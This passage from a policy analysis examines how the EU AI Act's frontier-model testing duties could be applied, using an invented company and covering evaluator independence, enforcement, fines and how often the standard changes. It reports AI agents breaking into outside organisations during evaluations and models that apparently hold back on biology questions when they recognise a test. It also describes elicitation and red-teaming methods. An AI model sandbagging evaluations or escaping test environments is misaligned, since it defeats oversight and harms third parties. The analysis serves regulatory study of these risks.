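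Meeting that condition depends more on access than on law. The hypothetical discovery about two days of extra training illustrates this. Customers of a finished AI service usually cannot retrain the model as freely as its developer can. Outside researchers can show that the idea works on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. The developer may reply that its own model is different, and only the developer can run the test that would settle the question. The AI Office should then ask the developer to run it, rather than ask the researchers to prove that the idea works on a model they have never had access to.

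The highest tier would go further, because a scientific finding that existing tests miss a danger would count even if nobody had a better test. But the KTA's experience suggests that, whatever the tier, officials will look for a practical text to apply, which somebody has to write.

### Who can check from outside?

The UK AI Security Institute runs the same simulated attacks on models from several developers, so it can compare companies in a way that no single company can. The government funds the institute, but it still needs the developers' cooperation because no British statute obliges a company to hand over a model before release.

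The European Commission has stronger powers under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including the source code. It can use these powers only when the provider's information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, so they are not a routine check on every release.

Private evaluators depend on the developers more directly. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Most outside assessments therefore use only public information and products. Readers often cannot tell under what conditions a test took place, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. An evaluator who needs the next contract also has a reason not to upset the client.

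Brundage and colleagues propose rules for auditors of AI developers similar to those for financial auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction. A separate body, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also suggest exploring ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

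Many of these authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they would benefit from more demand for audits. But they also know the contracts first-hand, and their description of how far developers control outside assessments is unflattering to their own field.

### The Scientific Panel

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts whom the developers do not pay. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country has between one and three experts on it. The Commission appointed all 60 on 1 June 2026, and it says in its description of the panel that most of them work in universities.

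Members of the expert panel may not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one during their term, and the EU publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. These rules are stricter than any that bind private evaluators.

The panel advises the AI Office on evaluation methods and other subjects. It can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which may lead the Commission to evaluate a model under Article 92. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel for 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

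The panel can advise the AI Office but cannot instruct it. Its advice could still carry considerable weight in court. If the rule in *Pfizer* applies here, the Office would need equally scientific reasons to reject an opinion that a provider's protocol was out of date. A provider that challenged the Office for following the opinion would also struggle to win.

The panel's members include Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who co-wrote The Future Society's memo on the state of the art, and Charlotte Stix, according to the University of Cambridge. Brundage and colleagues listed Stix with Apollo Research in January 2026. Some members therefore have direct experience of the methods they will judge, which the Commission's experts in the Munich microscope case lacked. But because frontier evaluation is a small field, such a panel will sometimes have to assess the work of colleagues, which makes published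 declarations of interest more important.

Panel members also sign declarations of confidentiality, so if they find a developer's test weak, the AI Office may know long before any outside researcher does.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged to match that commitment. A leading company went further than it had to and a competitor felt it should follow, which is how a standard rises.

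Evaluators who work inside the company could see tests as they happen, which would make it harder for the company to time the tests to suit itself. They could also notice when the company had tried a method but not adopted it, which would be the best remedy for stalling. METR's example framework suggests the access they would need. It gives external evaluators the most capable versions of a model, versions with minimal safeguards, and the model's reasoning traces (the steps it writes down while working on an answer).

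However, both companies can withdraw a voluntary pledge when it becomes inconvenient. The arrangement's value also depends on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and whether they may publish without the company's approval. If evaluators see much more but need the company's approval to publish, as METR did for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the company would learn more, but the AI Office and the public would have little to compare.

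### Evidence channels and a public register

The Future Society and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative propose a procedure that does not rely on the developers' goodwill. Experts would monitor risk management for gaps, for example when a new kind of risk appears. Anyone, including providers, academics and civil society groups, could then develop a measure to fill one and send the evidence to the AI Office. The Office, with the Scientific Panel's help if necessary, would decide whether the measure had become the state of the art and announce the result.

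The memo makes five recommendations to the AI Office:

- issue guidance on how to judge whether a measure works
- set up secure channels for submitting and sharing evidence
- let the Scientific Panel give opinions on disputed claims
- regularly ask existing networks of researchers and government institutes about new developments
- keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details

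The secure channels are the most useful part, because a standard stops improving when the people who know of a better method have no reason to reveal it. A university team would have a reason, and a secure channel would let it send the AI Office full instructions for getting more out of a model without giving them to criminals. Companies would still have little reason to submit methods that make their own work harder.

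The Office could partly solve that problem by comparing the reports it receives from several providers. If one company gives its model extra training before a test and another does not, the Office can ask the second company why, without naming the first. Competitors and researchers can't make that comparison because they see only summaries.

A register would also make it harder for a standard to fall unnoticed. If most providers dropped a demanding test, the entry would stay until the Office decided to remove it, and the Office would have to defend that decision. But companies may treat the list as all they have to do. An outdated entry would then do the same harm as an outdated cryptography guideline.

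The register would share some of the Seville working groups' problems, including slowness and dependence on company data. It could work faster than they do if the Office added methods one at a time instead of revising a whole document at once. But someone has to reproduce each submitted method before the Office lists it, and doing so for the newest models again requires access to them.

### The developers' case

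Developers can fairly say that they are best placed to test their own models. They can start testing during training, months before anyone outside has seen the model, and run thousands of attempts on their own computers. If outsiders test only the finished product, they may find a danger too late for the company to change the training.

Access depends on the company's permission, but companies in other industries regularly grant it. Brundage and colleagues point out that firms share sensitive information under strict terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and testers who try to break into their networks. For AI, they suggest that a few members of the auditing team could see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a non-disclosure agreement.

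Developers also have much of the expertise. Few outside groups could have afforded OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for faults, because a flawed coding test can make its products seem worse than they are. Developers have much less reason to look for flaws in a test for dangerous abilities, because those flaws can make a model seem safer than it is. Their expertise is needed, but someone with a different interest should check the results.

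Developers have good reason to refuse to publish some tests, and this is the best argument for secrecy. A good set of questions about biological weapons would reveal which steps are difficult, and publishing it could also spoil the test for later models.

The need to keep test questions secret does not justify keeping everything secret. The developer can usually separate the number of attempts, the tools, the amount of extra training and the scoring rules from the questions, and the AI Office needs these details to compare two protocols. Evaluators with security clearance can check the questions. Similarly, in the Unterweser judgment, the secrecy of classified papers about terrorism did not excuse the authority from proper judicial review.

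## What would each tier require of a developer testing a frontier model?

Larkfield, an invented company, plans to release a new model in the EU on 1 March. The model is powerful enough to fall under Article 55 of the AI Act, and Larkfield has signed the Code of Practice. The engineers are worried because the model is good at breaking into computers and answers nearly every question in a standard virology benchmark, including some that working virologists get wrong.

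Larkfield and four of the five other providers test hacking ability with the same routine. One copy of the model attacks a simulated company network twenty times, and the testers count how often it takes control of the last machine. Larkfield's model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts, or 10%. Signatories of the Code must decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. Larkfield has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards before release if it succeeds in more than 20% of attempts.

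In mid-November a rival published a better routine, in which several copies of the model attack the network together and share notes. It raised the success rate of the rival's model from 10% to 45%. In mid-January a university team found a similar gain with an open-weight model. Larkfield would need twelve working days to run the new routine.

The biological risk is harder to test. The high benchmark score means Larkfield can't rule out the danger, but it doesn't show whether the model would help an amateur grow a virus in a laboratory. A trial with volunteers could measure that help, but not in time for the launch.

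### The same release under three standards

Under the generally recognised rules of technology, Larkfield has to run the tests that most providers run and trust, which it has already done. It does not have to use the rival's routine until most other providers have adopted it, so it could release the model with its score of 10%. For biology, the benchmark is the only test that the whole trade accepts, so Larkfield would have met its duty even though nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.

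The state of technology is the tier that fits Article 55 best. Under it, the rival's routine binds Larkfield once the routine's practical suitability is assured. In November the gain from the routine was only one company's claim about its own model. By mid-January a second team had reproduced the gain, and Larkfield still had six weeks before launch, so it must run the new routine or one that is equally good. If the model then succeeds in 9 of 20 attempts, Larkfield has passed its own limit of 20% and must add safeguards or postpone the release. The outcome differs between the two cases because of the legal standard, since the model is the same.

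If the university team had published on 25 February, Larkfield could not have finished a new test in time. The sensible reading is that Larkfield may complete the tests already under way, take the new result into account when judging the risk, and test again soon after the release. Under the Code, an update should follow within a "reasonable amount of time", with no fixed deadline. Twenty business days would be a fair guide, since the Code allows that as enough for most evaluations.

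For biology, the state of technology would require a combination of the best usable methods. Larkfield would give the model extra training on virology before running the benchmark, and have biologists try to get dangerous advice out of it. It might also run a small study in which volunteers attempt harmless stand-in tasks, if the cost is proportionate to what the study could add. If the results are inconclusive, Article 55(1)(a) requires no further testing, but Article 55(1)(b) still requires Larkfield to reduce the risk.

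Under the "state of science and technology" standard, the November paper would count at once if its findings were scientifically tenable. Larkfield would also have to act on warnings that come without a test. If researchers had good evidence that models sometimes hold back on biology questions when they recognise an evaluation, and nobody could yet detect this, Larkfield could not practically exclude the harm by testing. It would have to wait for a better test or change the model so that the test is unnecessary, for instance by removing virology from the training data, much as a reactor company might seek a design that does not need the missing sensor.

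| Question | Generally recognised rules of technology | State of technology | State of science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tests must Larkfield run? | The benchmarks and the network test, as most providers run them | The most advanced tests that others have reproduced, including the network test with cooperating copies and red-teaming by biologists | All of these, and whatever else the latest research shows is necessary |
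| Does the rival's published method bind it? | Not until most providers use it | Yes, from mid-January, when a second team reproduced the gain | Yes, from November, if the findings are tenable |
| What if no mature method exists? | It has nothing more to test | It uses the best methods available and must still reduce the risk | It may not release the model |
| How soon must it adopt a new method? | When the trade has done so, possibly after years | Before the next release if time allows, otherwise within weeks | As soon as the finding is credible |
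| What record must it keep? | The routine it followed and the results | A dated comparison with the alternatives, with reasons | Every tenable finding it considered, and the cautious assumptions it made where knowledge ran out |

The Code's rules on records come closest to the middle column, except for the comparison. The Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the release. Their report to the AI Office must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see how the model behaved instead of relying on the score.

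### When there is no licence to refuse

Under the nuclear clause, the authority would have refused a licence because the precaution needed against the biological risk does not exist. The AI Act does not require Larkfield to have a licence, and the Code leaves the decision to Larkfield. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it "as necessary".

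A company that wants to launch will be reluctant to conclude that it shouldn't. The safety margin makes a convenient answer somewhat harder to reach, because the Code requires the margin to allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Suppose that for Larkfield's last three models, methods discovered after release multiplied the measured success rate by about 2.5. Applying the same increase to the 10% from the old routine gives 25%, which is over the limit. Larkfield would have had to strengthen its safeguards even if the rival had never published.

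The margin works for hacking because there is a number to multiply, but there is no such number for biology. There, the cautious course is to assume that the model can give serious help and to ask whether the safeguards would stop a criminal from getting it. Red-teamers can at least partly answer that by counting the hours it takes to break a filter.

Larkfield can also release the model in stages, which the Code lists among its safety measures. It might first offer the model only through its own servers, block advanced virology for the public, and allow it for laboratories whose identity it has checked. It should not publish the model's parameters, because it can recall a model that runs only on its own servers but cannot retrieve copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

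After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A model that is no riskier than an approved older one is exempt. Outsiders might therefore find what Larkfield missed, but only after customers have started using the model.

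The European Commission's nearest equivalent to refusing a licence is its power to order interim measures under the procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. In urgent cases, it can use these measures to keep a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on first examination points to an infringement.

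Under the nuclear clause, the applicant loses if serious doubt remains, whereas here the Commission must produce evidence of a breach. The Commission will also usually learn of the problem late. Signatories must settle their general safety framework at least two weeks before a release and send it to the AI Office within five business days. But the report on the model itself is not due until launch day, and the Office may allow another 15 business days if they supply a shorter version in the meantime. An interim order would therefore more often interrupt a release than prevent one.

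Larkfield might also challenge the Commission's power to order a model kept off the market. The Act tells the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and Larkfield could argue that such an order goes well beyond that. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model. No court has yet decided the point.

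### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office uses them on its behalf. Under Article 91 the Office can demand documents and information, and in this case it would ask Larkfield which routine it had used on the simulated network, when it had read the rival's paper, and whether anyone had tried the new method.

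If the answers are insufficient, the Office can consult the board of member states and use its power under Article 92 to test the model itself. The procedural rules make this power stronger than the Act's wording suggests. Access can include the model's weights and the servers it runs on, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging so the company can't see what the testers asked. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly as its experts, but must consider any contracts they have had with providers in at least the previous twelve months.

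Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55. The Commission therefore has no express power to tell Larkfield to run the better test. It can request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The easiest way round the gap is probably negotiation, in which the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk and the Commission can make them binding.

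Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the relevant rules, including Article 55, refuses information or access, or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Larkfield had a turnover of €4 billion, so its ceiling is €120 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the ceiling would be €15 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the ceiling for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. It also describes a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that refuse information or access, but the article in the Act sets one limit for every kind of breach.

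The Act has no formula for setting a fine below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of the provider's commitments in a code of practice. Suppose it finds that Larkfield sold the model for five months relying on an outdated test, but ran the new test as soon as officials asked. If the Commission set the fine at a quarter of the maximum, Larkfield would pay €30 million.

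Before that, the Commission has to send Larkfield its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

### Who has to prove what

An authority that accuses a company of an infringement normally has to prove it, and in EU competition cases the judges give the company the benefit of the doubt. The Commission would therefore have to show both that Larkfield's test fell short and that Larkfield was at least negligent. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard is in a weaker position, because the Act requires it to demonstrate that its own methods are adequate.

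The tier determines how much evidence the Commission needs. Under the generally recognised rules of technology, it would have to prove that most providers already used the better routine, which they did not. Under the state of technology, it would have to establish when the rival published, when the university team reproduced the result, and whether Larkfield could have run the routine at a reasonable cost. Under the state of science and technology, a credible finding of danger would be enough, and Larkfield would have to dispel the doubt.

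The negligence requirement gives the provider some protection when the standard moves quickly. If the better method had appeared in an obscure journal two weeks before the launch, Larkfield might have infringed Article 55 without being negligent, in which case the Commission could not fine it. The Commission would have little difficulty showing at least negligence if Larkfield's engineers had discussed the rival's paper by email and decided against a new test because it would delay the release.

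Larkfield can take any of these decisions to the EU courts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. The judges would be cautious about comparing two test routines, but the European Court of Justice held in *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P), a 2005 merger case, that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusion. If the Commission had relied on the rival's paper alone without looking at the university's results, it could lose because its evidence was incomplete.

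The biological half of the case would be harder for the Commission. There is no recognised method for measuring the risk, which was also the problem with the red kites, and a court would hesitate to punish Larkfield for choosing one of several defensible tests. The Commission would do better to rely on point (b) of Article 55 and argue that Larkfield released the model widely knowing it could not measure the risk.

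Judges have more freedom over the amount of a fine than over the technical findings, because they have unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A court might agree that Larkfield broke the rules and still halve the €30 million fine because the university's confirmation was only six weeks old at launch.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

For a year before August 2026, the AI Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. His firm represents providers in the EU, so he saw the requests from their side.

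Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had asked the largest companies what they had in place, how they had used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models already on the market (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She called the use of outside experts an obligation under the AI Act. The Commission can hold signatories to that through the Code, but a non-signatory like Meta could reply that Article 55 does not mention outside experts. In the summer, the Office had asked experts for advice on which evaluators count as independent and qualified (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

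The first real dispute concerns the tests themselves. During evaluations, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations. On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Both companies have signed the Code, which requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

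The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had not fined any provider under Article 101.

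It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about its scope. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A decision on that point would matter to Larkfield, whose own test releases several cooperating copies of a model onto a simulated network.

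The seemingly slow progress is not unusual. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office has fewer people for the work. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff dealt with AI safety, and Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

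The Office may get help from inside the companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel through which people who work with providers can report possible violations. If Larkfield's engineers had privately tried the rival's routine, seen 45% and shelved the result, one of them could tell the Office, which could not learn this from an outside test.

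### Mistakes that providers could easily make

Larkfield's signature on the Code doesn't show that it has done what the Code requires. Signing still has some value. According to Christoph, the Commission has said that signatories can expect more trust and non-signatories more requests for information, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

It might also point out that five of the six providers use the same routine, but that would be a defence only under the lowest tier. An official should still ask what the sixth provider does.

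It is dangerous to treat a passed test as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose Larkfield adds safeguards and the success rate falls to 5%, well under its 20% limit. If the attempts are independent, a criminal who makes sixty attempts still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). Larkfield also chose the limit itself, and the test doesn't show whether that limit was sensible.

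The AI Office receives the report on the model but does not license the model, and can ask about it long after the launch, so silence from the Office does not amount to approval either.

### How often should the standard change?

In emissions law, up to nine years can pass between the first meeting of a Seville working group and the last new permit. Tests for AI models become outdated much faster. Epoch AI, a research group, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

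The comparison is slightly unfair to Seville. FrontierMath doesn't test for anything dangerous, and a saturated benchmark no longer distinguishes the strongest models, but that doesn't make its method faulty. If a model saturates a hacking test, the testers have learned that it can do everything in the test, which is important to know. Rules about how to test also last longer than the test problems. A rule that testers should give the model the tools a criminal would have will still be good advice when every current network simulation is obsolete.

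The drafters' suggestion of a review every two years seems right for the Code's general requirements, and providers need that much stability to plan. A list of specific tests and elicitation methods should change more often. Every six months is reasonable, because signatories must already send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least that often, with a few exceptions. With an annual review, a test that stopped being useful just after a review would stay on the list for nearly a year, which is most of the useful life of a benchmark like FrontierMath Tier 4.

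When a second team reproduces a method that reveals much more of a model's ability, as the university did with the rival's routine, the Office should add it at once rather than wait six months, and set a date from which providers must use it. Twenty business days would again be a sensible default, with longer for methods that need new equipment or human volunteers.

The Office already collects some of the material for such reviews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of new capabilities and incidents. The Office would still need more people than it has now to check the submitted methods.

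A drawback of changing tests often is that scores from different tests can't be compared. If Larkfield switched to the new routine and its next model scored 45%, nobody could tell whether the model or the routine had caused the rise. Providers should therefore run the old test alongside the new one for at least one generation of models. The old routine takes little time, and comparing the two scores would also show how much the earlier tests had missed, which is the figure Larkfield needs for its safety margin.
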